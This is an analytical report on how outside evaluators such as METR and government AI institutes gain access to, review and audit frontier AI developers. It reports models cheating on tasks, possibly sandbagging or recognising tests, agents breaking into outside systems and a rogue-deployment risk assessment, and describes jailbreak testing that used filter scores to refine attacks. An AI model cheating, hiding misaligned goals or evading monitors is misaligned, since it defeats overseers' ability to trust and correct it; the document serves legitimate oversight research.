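They found that write access, the ability to change a model's internals, carries the most risk. They rated it high-risk for tampering, getting round safeguards, harmful use and access that lasts too long. Someone who can only read the internals might steal the model but can't alter it for every later user. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results carry the least risk overall, but every kind of access carries some, and querying has one high rating, for getting round safeguards.

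Ordinary customers can already query a released model, so an evaluator who does the same adds little risk. The risk is greater when the evaluator has an unreleased version or one without safeguards. The developer may also have asked the evaluator to try to get around the safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are still theoretical. Most of their real examples come from settings other than evaluation. One of the closest to evaluation is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. Nobody has measured how often evaluators cause these losses, so the matrix is best read as organised expert judgment about where to look for problems.

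Recent incidents do support its finding that stolen logins and lingering access make every other risk worse. The reported intrusion into Claude Mythos Preview involved a contractor's credentials, and a thief used a stolen key to run up charges on METR's account. Neither incident required an evaluator to have white-box access.

The authors propose three kinds of controls:

- **Technical controls** include secure computing environments, login checks with more than one factor and credentials that expire automatically. These are the developer's responsibility.
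- **Procedural controls** include screening and training staff, reviewing records of what evaluators did and having a checklist for the end of a project. The two sides share most of these.
- **Contractual controls** include duties to destroy data, report a breach and tell the developer promptly about a dangerous capability. They also include legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith.

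The list has no entry for tampering with a model, the greatest danger shown in the matrix. Another entry does recommend confining fine-tuning to an isolated environment.

The matrix also covers only the risks of giving access. Hurel and colleagues say that restricted access can stop evaluators from finding problems, but the matrix has no column for dangers that evaluators miss because they saw too little. A developer that used the matrix alone would therefore find only reasons to refuse each request.

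Hurel and colleagues borrowed the labels AL1 to AL3 and suggested that the whole field might adopt them, but they changed their definitions. Charnock and colleagues include a model's raw written reasoning and its standing instructions at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues place both at AL2. An evaluator told to expect "AL1 access" would need to ask which definition is meant.

### How sure an auditor can be

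An evaluator can know one model thoroughly and still know little about the company that made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the confidence that an audit gives in its conclusions, and treats the whole company as the subject of the audit. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, released the paper when he launched a nonprofit called AVERI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI plans pilot audits but mainly wants to make it possible for others to do the auditing (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*).

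Their main worry is what they call an abstraction error, which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from examining a part. An auditor might find that a company's flagship product is well controlled and miss a riskier model that only employees use. It might test a product and not know that the company connected it to a new tool the next day. Or it might judge the public service secure while the servers that store the weights are exposed.

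The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At each one the auditor checks more and assumes less.

| Level | Main evidence | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box tests over a few weeks or months; some internal documents; written statements from the company | That most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access over several months; decision records; interviews; samples of training and testing logs | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it |
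| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models over several years; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

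After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could notice an obvious safety failure or a policy that contradicts the company's documents, but would probably miss deliberate concealment or a gap between the documents and what employees do.

At AAL-2 the auditor tries to reproduce some of the company's own test results. It also checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It can compare the company's release checklist with the records of a real release and ask the people involved what happened. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but a company that set out to hide an entire model might succeed.

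AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. The auditor would track the company's computing power and how it is used, so that a large undisclosed training run would leave an unexplained gap. The company could not pay the auditor directly. Even so, the authors think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were extremely high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases, including possible agreements between the United States and China, and borrowed from the methods states use to verify arms control treaties.

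A high assurance level means that an auditor can be very confident in its conclusions, which may be that the company's safeguards are poor. Conclusions also go out of date, especially at AAL-1, because models and settings change often.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They described AAL-1 as achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. AAL-3 and AAL-4 therefore still require research, and nobody yet knows whether an AAL-4 audit would catch a company that tried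 to cheat.

The assurance levels resemble the access levels, with black-box, grey-box and white-box access in the same order. The groups that proposed them overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. Casper co-wrote all three papers that call for deeper access, and several of Brundage's co-authors took part in the RUSI project. Many of the co-authors also work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more access and more demand for audits, though their arguments may still be right.

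An audit can also rank high on the access scale but low on the assurance scale. For example, giving an evaluator white-box access to one model for six weeks could qualify as AL3, the top access level. If the evaluator saw nothing of the company's other models and interviewed nobody, its conclusions about the company would still provide little more assurance than AAL-1.

### How these scales differ from the general one

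| Scale | What rises from level to level | Who leads | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scale of collaboration | How much two organisations share | Varies with the level in some versions | Not covered |
| AL1 to AL3 | What the evaluator can use and learn | The developer chooses the level | Not covered |
| RUSI matrix | What the developer could lose (rated by kind of access, without levels) | The developer decides on requests for access | Covers disclosure to the developer, but not a right to publish |
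| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | How sure the auditor is | The auditor should choose its methods at every level | The public should get at least a summary at every level |

On the general scale, AL1, AL2 and AL3 would all count as resource exchange, because in each the developer provides non-public information and the use of a model, but the two sides need not plan a test together. A higher access level need not mean closer collaboration, since a developer and an evaluator could run a joint test in which the evaluator had only black-box access. Working in the developer's offices, which Casper and colleagues suggest as a way to protect secrets, need not mean closer collaboration either.

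Charnock and colleagues treat access almost entirely as the developer's choice, describing what a company might share depending on whether it cares more about security or accurate results. Hurel and colleagues likewise expect developers to consult the matrix when an evaluator asks for access. This approach is realistic, but it comes close to what Himmelman calls betterment, a process that the larger institution controls.

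Brundage and colleagues would give auditors more power, letting them choose their own methods and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors and respond to the draft, and the auditor should record the company's objections. The company's board would receive the full report, and the company could publish a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions. These are requirements for a good audit at any level, so a reader cannot tell from a label such as AAL-2 alone whether a particular auditor was free to publish.

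The assurance scale differs most from the general scale on trust. Himmelman expected trust to grow as organisations worked more closely. On the assurance scale, the auditor relies less on the developer's honesty at each step, and at AAL-4 it plans for the possibility that the developer is trying to deceive it. The developer also has to reveal more of its secrets to the auditor, so it needs either more trust in the auditor or stronger controls on what the auditor can take away.

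## METR and the developers from 2022 to September 2026

METR has worked with the same few developers for years under very different terms, so its history shows how the terms of a collaboration can change between the same parties. It started in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. METR says it became a separate organisation under its present name in December 2023.

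### Early tests and the argument over access

The team published its first evaluation in March 2023, covering OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies let the team use models before release to test how well the models could act on their own. This was already a limited form of resource exchange. The team worked under nondisclosure agreements, and METR later wrote that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

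Some people nevertheless came to think of METR as a watchdog. METR published a post to correct them, because it did not officially oversee the leading companies and could not promise to raise the alarm if something went badly wrong. A METR representative later said the organization wanted to avoid "safety-washing", or making a company look more careful than it is.

In 2024 a blogger who tracked the companies' safety practices complained that they barely used external evaluators. As far as the blogger could tell, METR had received no special access since the first half of 2023. The blogger at first knew of only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had shared one with the British government's institute, and the blogger called the sharing minimal. According to a correction, Google had also given several outside groups black-box access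 to Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, and they could turn its safety filters down or off.

The blogger did not count ordinary red-teaming, in which a company invites a few experts to spend perhaps ten hours each trying to make a model misbehave. An evaluator, by contrast, might spend around 10,000 hours building its tests. METR's own record fits the complaint, since *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's published evaluations and shows none between March 2023 and August 2024.

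In explaining the gap, Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. Someone who had worked on the evaluators' side gave a deliberately simplified account of why this was so, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems it used to run its models while METR needed a model that stayed online, could handle a lot of work, and had proper controls on who could use it. The same person said that both organisations were also growing fast and kept changing their points of contact.

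These difficulties seem real but temporary. The same person thought that once the systems were in place, granting access took little more than clicking a button. Developers still had to trust the evaluator not to leak anything or damage their reputation without good cause.

Others doubted that evaluators had much to offer. One commenter recalled a company employee saying that outsiders were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. But an Anthropic employee was more supportive, saying that the field urgently needed widely respected third parties that could do this job competently.

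METR's representative accepted part of this, agreeing that METR could not commit to testing models for every leading company at short notice. But the representative thought the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. The representative also named three things that would take METR less work than a full evaluation: commenting on a company's safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice with the company, or placing an employee inside to observe. METR has since done versions of all three. Its capacity has also grown, with about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

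Everyone in this argument had something to defend, and later events do not settle it. METR resumed publishing evaluations in August 2024, which could mean that the engineering problems had passed or that the companies had become more willing.

### From testing models to checking assumptions

Between August 2024 and September 2026, METR published eleven evaluations that it describes as partnerships, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The collaboration was again resource exchange, with METR running its own tests on models the developers provided.

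METR was also becoming less satisfied with testing models just before release. In January 2025 it argued that a model can be dangerous before the public uses it, so a test timed to the launch can come too late. Test scores can also mislead evaluators who don't know how the developer trained the model.

For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that had to hold for the results to mean what they seemed to mean. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review revealed many cases of the model cheating on tasks.

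### Reviewing OpenAI's methods

A document review can cover things that evaluators can't learn by prompting a model, such as how the developer trained it or how the developer monitors its own AI agents. It also needs much less engineering than an evaluation, because the developer only has to supply documents and people who can answer questions. Its weakness is that the developer produces most of the evidence.

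OpenAI asked for this kind of help before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall published weights, and people who download them can train the model further. OpenAI therefore tried to make the model dangerous by training it on biology and cybersecurity tasks, to learn whether a malicious actor could push it to "High", a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy.

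OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI limited recommendations to extra tests and better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, all of which it had to be able to carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

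METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI's decision on whether to class a new model as High might therefore depend heavily on this test.

In response to the advice, OpenAI added laboratory instructions with deliberate errors to the training data, and reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA after finding that the old one overstated performance. It also published results that helped show whether a model was refusing to answer or was unable to. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one of the nine only partly addressed.

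That recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or how it set them. METR could therefore improve the measurement, but did not know which result would have led OpenAI to class the model as High.

This was information sharing in the full sense, since OpenAI disclosed non-public material and changed its plans because of the response. OpenAI led throughout.

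### Reviewing Anthropic's case on sabotage

Anthropic gave METR a broader task in the same year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research or planting hidden flaws in code. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

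The report relied on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

The relationship had grown gradually. A few METR employees had already commented on early drafts as individuals before the official review began on August 20, 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic then provided:

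- the full report, including passages it planned to redact;
- a draft of a separate review by one of its internal teams;
- sample data from its earlier tests of the model's behaviour;
- internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy.

Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of the model.

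METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. One item was whether training had directly rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

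This is the best example in the review of what an outsider can add. Anthropic already had the relevant facts somewhere in the company, and METR got them into the report by asking a precise question and following up, without needing additional model access.

The checks on Anthropic's answers were much weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic let METR arrange private interviews and posted an open call for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview was unlikely to expose deliberate deception.

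METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of "effective compute", which express a model's progress as the computing power needed to achieve it with unchanged algorithms. Anthropic used the estimates to help rule out a dramatic leap in capability between models. METR acknowledged that it had taken many claims in good faith and that its methods would fail if a developer tried to game the review.

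METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might behave in misaligned ways almost instinctively, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. The model might also recognise a test without mentioning it in that reasoning, and behave better during the test. METR thought both unlikely in a model with such limited abilities, but it thought Anthropic had dismissed them too confidently.

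An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Anthropic's revisions account for much of the drop, although Anthropic settled some points in conversation and METR raised some new ones.

### A harder review in 2026

Anthropic wrote a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, and sent it to METR on February 11, 2026. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, Anthropic revised its report, and METR then revised its review. In March METR (2026) published both versions of its review and recommended the first, which covers Anthropic's original argument.

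By then METR had evidence of actual misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. The comparison is rough because METR did not test the two models under identical conditions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats such cases as mild in themselves. But Anthropic's assessment had missed some of them, so it might have missed other things too.

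METR also questioned how Anthropic had shown that the model's abilities were limited. The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members. According to the report, none of them believed that improvements to the tools around the model could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to Anthropic's system card, three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, and recommended tests that could set a firmer upper limit on what the model could do.

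Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In one reply, it disclosed that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones but did not resolve this one.

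The next review was more critical of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) assessed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that a model might automate research and development. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

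METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it was persuaded by its own later tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, not by Anthropic's evidence. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic proposed changes, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which takes them into account, still finds the conclusion inadequately supported.

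METR agreed with Anthropic after each of these reviews, but its confidence in the conclusions came increasingly from outside the documents. Reporting only that METR agreed would therefore have become more misleading over time.

METR published two further reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one in October on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one in November on automated research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post from that autumn, thezvi summed up METR's position as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

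All the Anthropic reviews were information sharing. Anthropic's employees spent time on them, mostly explaining documents, but the two sides ran no tests together. METR decided which points to challenge in the arguments Anthropic chose to submit.

### Four companies at once

The Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR chose this question itself. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16.

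Each company gave METR access to its internal models and described how it used and monitored AI, what the models could do, and how fast progress was going. METR combined this with the developers' system cards, other published research and its own tests of public models.

The exercise assessed companies as a whole and was not tied to a product launch. This addresses METR's earlier complaint about testing before release, since a model the public never uses can still write code and run experiments inside the company. It also lets METR repeat the exercise at regular intervals, and METR lists a second one for August to October 2026.

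METR organised its evidence into "means" (the harmful actions agents could take), "motive" (whether they might attempt them) and "opportunity" (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but did not have the means to make one robust enough to withstand serious security and monitoring.

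METR did not claim that any agents had done this, but it expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months because the models were improving quickly.

This was resource exchange with a lot of information sharing, and METR took more of the lead than in its document reviews. METR had already published several evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its list of evaluations shows no partnership with Google or Meta, though it may have had earlier private contact with them, and both still gave it access to internal models. Evidently, this kind of access did not require a long public record of working together.

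### What was new in the terms

METR says the companies gave it more editorial independence and more direct access than in previous outside evaluations. Under an earlier agreement, for example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post reporting the results of its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The terms of the document reviews varied.

| METR's work | What the developer could do before publication | What changed in METR's text |
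|---|---|---|
| Review of gpt-oss methods | Approve or reject the post | METR removed a comparison with OpenAI's confidential draft |
| Review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report | Check it for confidential information, by informal understanding | Nothing |
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report | Redact sensitive information, and veto publication altogether | METR made one minor issue less specific |
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | METR dropped some supporting details and made minor edits |

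Anthropic had a broad veto over the Opus 4.6 review, but using it would have been awkward because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that it was doing the review, and people would have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

The Frontier Risk Report came close to that. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication and could comment on the report but not block it. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text noted otherwise, though readers had to accept METR's judgement about what was important.

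The terms were in one respect weaker than those for the Opus 4.6 review, though, because any company could withdraw silently. If a fifth company had joined and then left after an unflattering private report, the public would not have known. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, so a reader could learn about the industry's risk but would have trouble working out which company managed it worst. This probably made it easier for the companies to take part.

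METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and to the public. A reader who commented under its summary said that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for any single company under a voluntary scheme, though a company that refused after its three main rivals had agreed would also lose something.

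### Staff inside the companies

While the four-company exercise was under way, METR was completing its three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring, for which it had embedded a researcher in the company. An Anthropic employee had proposed the project. METR published an account in March 2026, and some further findings first became public in the Frontier Risk Report. METR had by then reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage reports, so each side knew how the other handled confidential material. The placement counts at least as resource exchange, and would count as joint testing if Anthropic's staff helped plan the tests. METR's descriptions are too brief to show whether they did.

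OpenAI agreed to a similar placement from July 21 to August 11, 2026, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. The public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. Both organisations expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The researchers probably saw more of OpenAI's internal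 workings than METR had in any earlier evaluation of its models, but METR had less freedom to publish than it had with the Frontier Risk Report.

### Investigating incidents

In the summer of 2026, METR took on a different kind of work, investigating an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. That month METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying how training might have encouraged the behaviour. It then examined this one with Redwood Research. METR's *Featured Research* dates their report to August 26 and labels the work a partnership. The report covers the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Critics objected to the word "independent" in its title, because OpenAI could redact the text and might limit METR's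 access in future. These are good reasons to read the report carefully, but they do not show that OpenAI distorted the findings. The work was at least information sharing, and OpenAI again controlled much of the information.

In September Anthropic agreed to a METR investigation of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The investigation was to last eight weeks and could be extended, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). The article is a partisan attack that presents METR as compromised by personal ties to Anthropic's leadership and by links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Such ties can bias an investigator and should be disclosed, but the article gives no example of a finding they changed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*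 makes the more practical objection that developers still have considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. The Anthropic investigation, like the one at OpenAI, started as information sharing, but in mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported.

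## Joint testing with government institutes in Britain and the United States

The British and American government institutes got broad promises of access much sooner than METR, which tested GPT-4 in 2023 without the access it thought a proper evaluation needed and spent the next three years negotiating better terms. The British institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was testing unreleased models within its first year. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in February 2025. The American institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with AI companies in August 2024 that covered each company's major new models.

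### What a government brings

Governments have information that private evaluators lack. To judge whether a model could contribute to an attack, an evaluator needs some idea of how the attack would unfold. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that this often requires highly sensitive information about the people who might carry it out. A biologist at a nonprofit can tell whether a model's answer is correct, but an intelligence agency might also know which step a particular group is stuck on. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives similar reasons for working with governments, citing their expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

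Governments also have established procedures for protecting secrets. UK AISI follows the British government's rules for commercially sensitive information and regularly has specialists try to break into its systems. It divides its staff into groups, each with a list of named members, and gives people only the information they need for their work. Like METR, it uses code names, with one for each main company and one for each pre-release test. A developer can ask about these procedures before it shares anything.

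A public institute has no product to sell and needs no income from developers, so it has less reason than a commercial evaluator to please them. But it has a political stake in keeping access to their models. Britain has no major AI developer, and in September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a leading role for UK AISI in AI regulation and safety during a trip to the United Nations, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Losing access would embarrass the government as well as the institute, which gives developers some leverage.

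These advantages make it easier to start with a high level of collaboration but don't guarantee it. The blogger who criticised the companies in 2024 described Google DeepMind's early sharing with the British institute as minimal.

### The American agreements

In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency that houses the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced that the institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing their risks, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). Jackson (2024) described them as not legally binding in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

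CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. They also cover testing before and after release, as well as research on AI capabilities and security. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

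MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that by then CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made under the previous administration, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

All five agreements provide for resource exchange, and the research could grow into joint testing. But a memorandum isn't evidence of how much joint testing the parties went on to do.

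In April 2024, the two institutes also agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute. If a developer works with both, the institutes may therefore share their findings about its models.

### Attacking Anthropic's safeguards

According to Anthropic's 2025 account, both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to catch jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's protections). They tested the filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, and continued to find weaknesses afterwards.

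Anthropic says that the work began with consultations and developed over about a year into continuing access at various stages of development. It provided much more than a login:

| What Anthropic provided | What the testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Early versions of the filters | Find weaknesses before the filters went into use |
| Models with no safeguards, with some and with all of them | Develop an attack on an easy target, then adapt it to harder ones |
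| Models trained to help with any request | Measure what the model could do and judge how harmful its answers were |
| Design details, known weaknesses and the exact rules on forbidden content | Concentrate on the most promising places to attack |
| The filters' scores during testing | See whether a change had brought an attack closer to working |

With the scores, the testers had to guess much less. An ordinary attacker learns only whether a request got through. But if a filter rates a request 0.9 for danger and a reworded version 0.6, a tester who sees the scores knows that the rewording helped, even if the filter blocked both.

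Seeing a filter's responses counts as AL2, or grey-box access, under the levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Anthropic doesn't mention letting the institutes fine-tune its models or look at their activations, so the institutes had unusually deep access to the safeguards but not necessarily to the underlying models.

Anthropic and the institutes were in daily contact at critical times and held frequent technical meetings. The testers looked for weaknesses, Anthropic's engineers used the results to improve the filters, and the testers then got access to newer versions. Another round of testing is needed to show whether a repair works. Anthropic found that outside teams discovered more complex problems as they came to know its systems.

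Some attacks got past the filters with misleading text, and others by disguising harmful requests. Anthropic patched the first kind and improved its detection of the second. One attack worked so broadly that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. The testers also built software that repeatedly refined a weak attack until it was strong, and Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its filters at the time of publication.

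This counts as joint testing, the top level of the four-level scale. Staff from Anthropic and the institutes worked through the problem together, and Anthropic got better at defending its models. The institutes probably gained too, since their attack software should be useful elsewhere. Each side led part of the work. The testers devised the attacks, while Anthropic decided what they could attack and what to do about the results.

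According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, OpenAI also reported working voluntarily with both institutes to evaluate and strengthen its safeguards. Whittaker notes that UK AISI published its own update on September 13, 2025, in which it highlighted the deep access developers had given it. This supports Anthropic's description of the access, but the list of fixes above comes from Anthropic.

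Anthropic had an interest in presenting the work as a success. It chose which flaws to describe, and gave no total, measure of severity or repair times. But it also admitted that its early filters had a weakness serious enough to require a redesign, which it had little reason to invent. The account is good evidence that the testing was useful, but it doesn't show how secure the filters were afterwards.

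As in any joint team, the testers also judge something they helped to build. An institute could reduce this problem by having different people judge the finished filters, although few organisations have enough specialists to do this.

### What the British institute needs

UK AISI's *Early lessons* says that, to test a model well, the institute needs developers to provide the version they plan to release, a version that will help with anything, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and the means to fine-tune the model.

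It also wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the company's employees who know the model best. They can explain how to get the best performance from it and share the company's test results. If the institute's score is much lower than the company's, its testers may have set the model up badly.

Time is harder to provide, because the institute wants to report to the developer before the launch. UK AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress:

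- **Light** tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- **Standard** tests add work by hand, such as developing new attacks, and take one to two weeks.
- **Elevated** tests involve extensive work by experts, and sometimes trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task. They can take several weeks.

A worrying result at one tier of testing is supposed to trigger the next. If a developer allows only a week, the institute can run the light tests and perhaps begin the standard ones, so it could find a reason to investigate more deeply just as its time runs out. To avoid this, the institute has considered doing most of the work on an earlier model that closely resembles the final one, but nobody has settled how similar the two models must be.

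To save time, UK AISI writes down its methods, has them reviewed and drafts the form of the report before it sets up a new model for testing. This also makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation after seeing the results.

Finally, UK AISI suggests protecting its tests by having the developer guarantee that it will not record what the testers type into the model. Like SecureBio's private question set, this keeps the questions out of the next model's training.

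This differs from the institutes' tests of Anthropic's filters, where the engineers had to learn about the attacks in order to stop them. An evaluator should keep its questions secret when it wants to know what a model can do, but to help repair a safeguard, it has to reveal how it broke it. The same institute may therefore need to keep its distance from a developer in one test and work closely with it in another.

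UK AISI may also have findings that it can't readily give the developer. It was still working out how to disclose results that bear on national security. A private evaluator mostly worries about what the company will let it publish, but a government evaluator may have its own information to keep secret.

### The model that Britain did not get

By October 2025 UK AISI had tested over 30 models, according to a minister's written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

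On September 1, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cited the Financial Times. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model.

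Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving out the institute. It said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It also said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction.

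On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". An executive order earlier in the year had already provided for developers to voluntarily give the US government a preview of some models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

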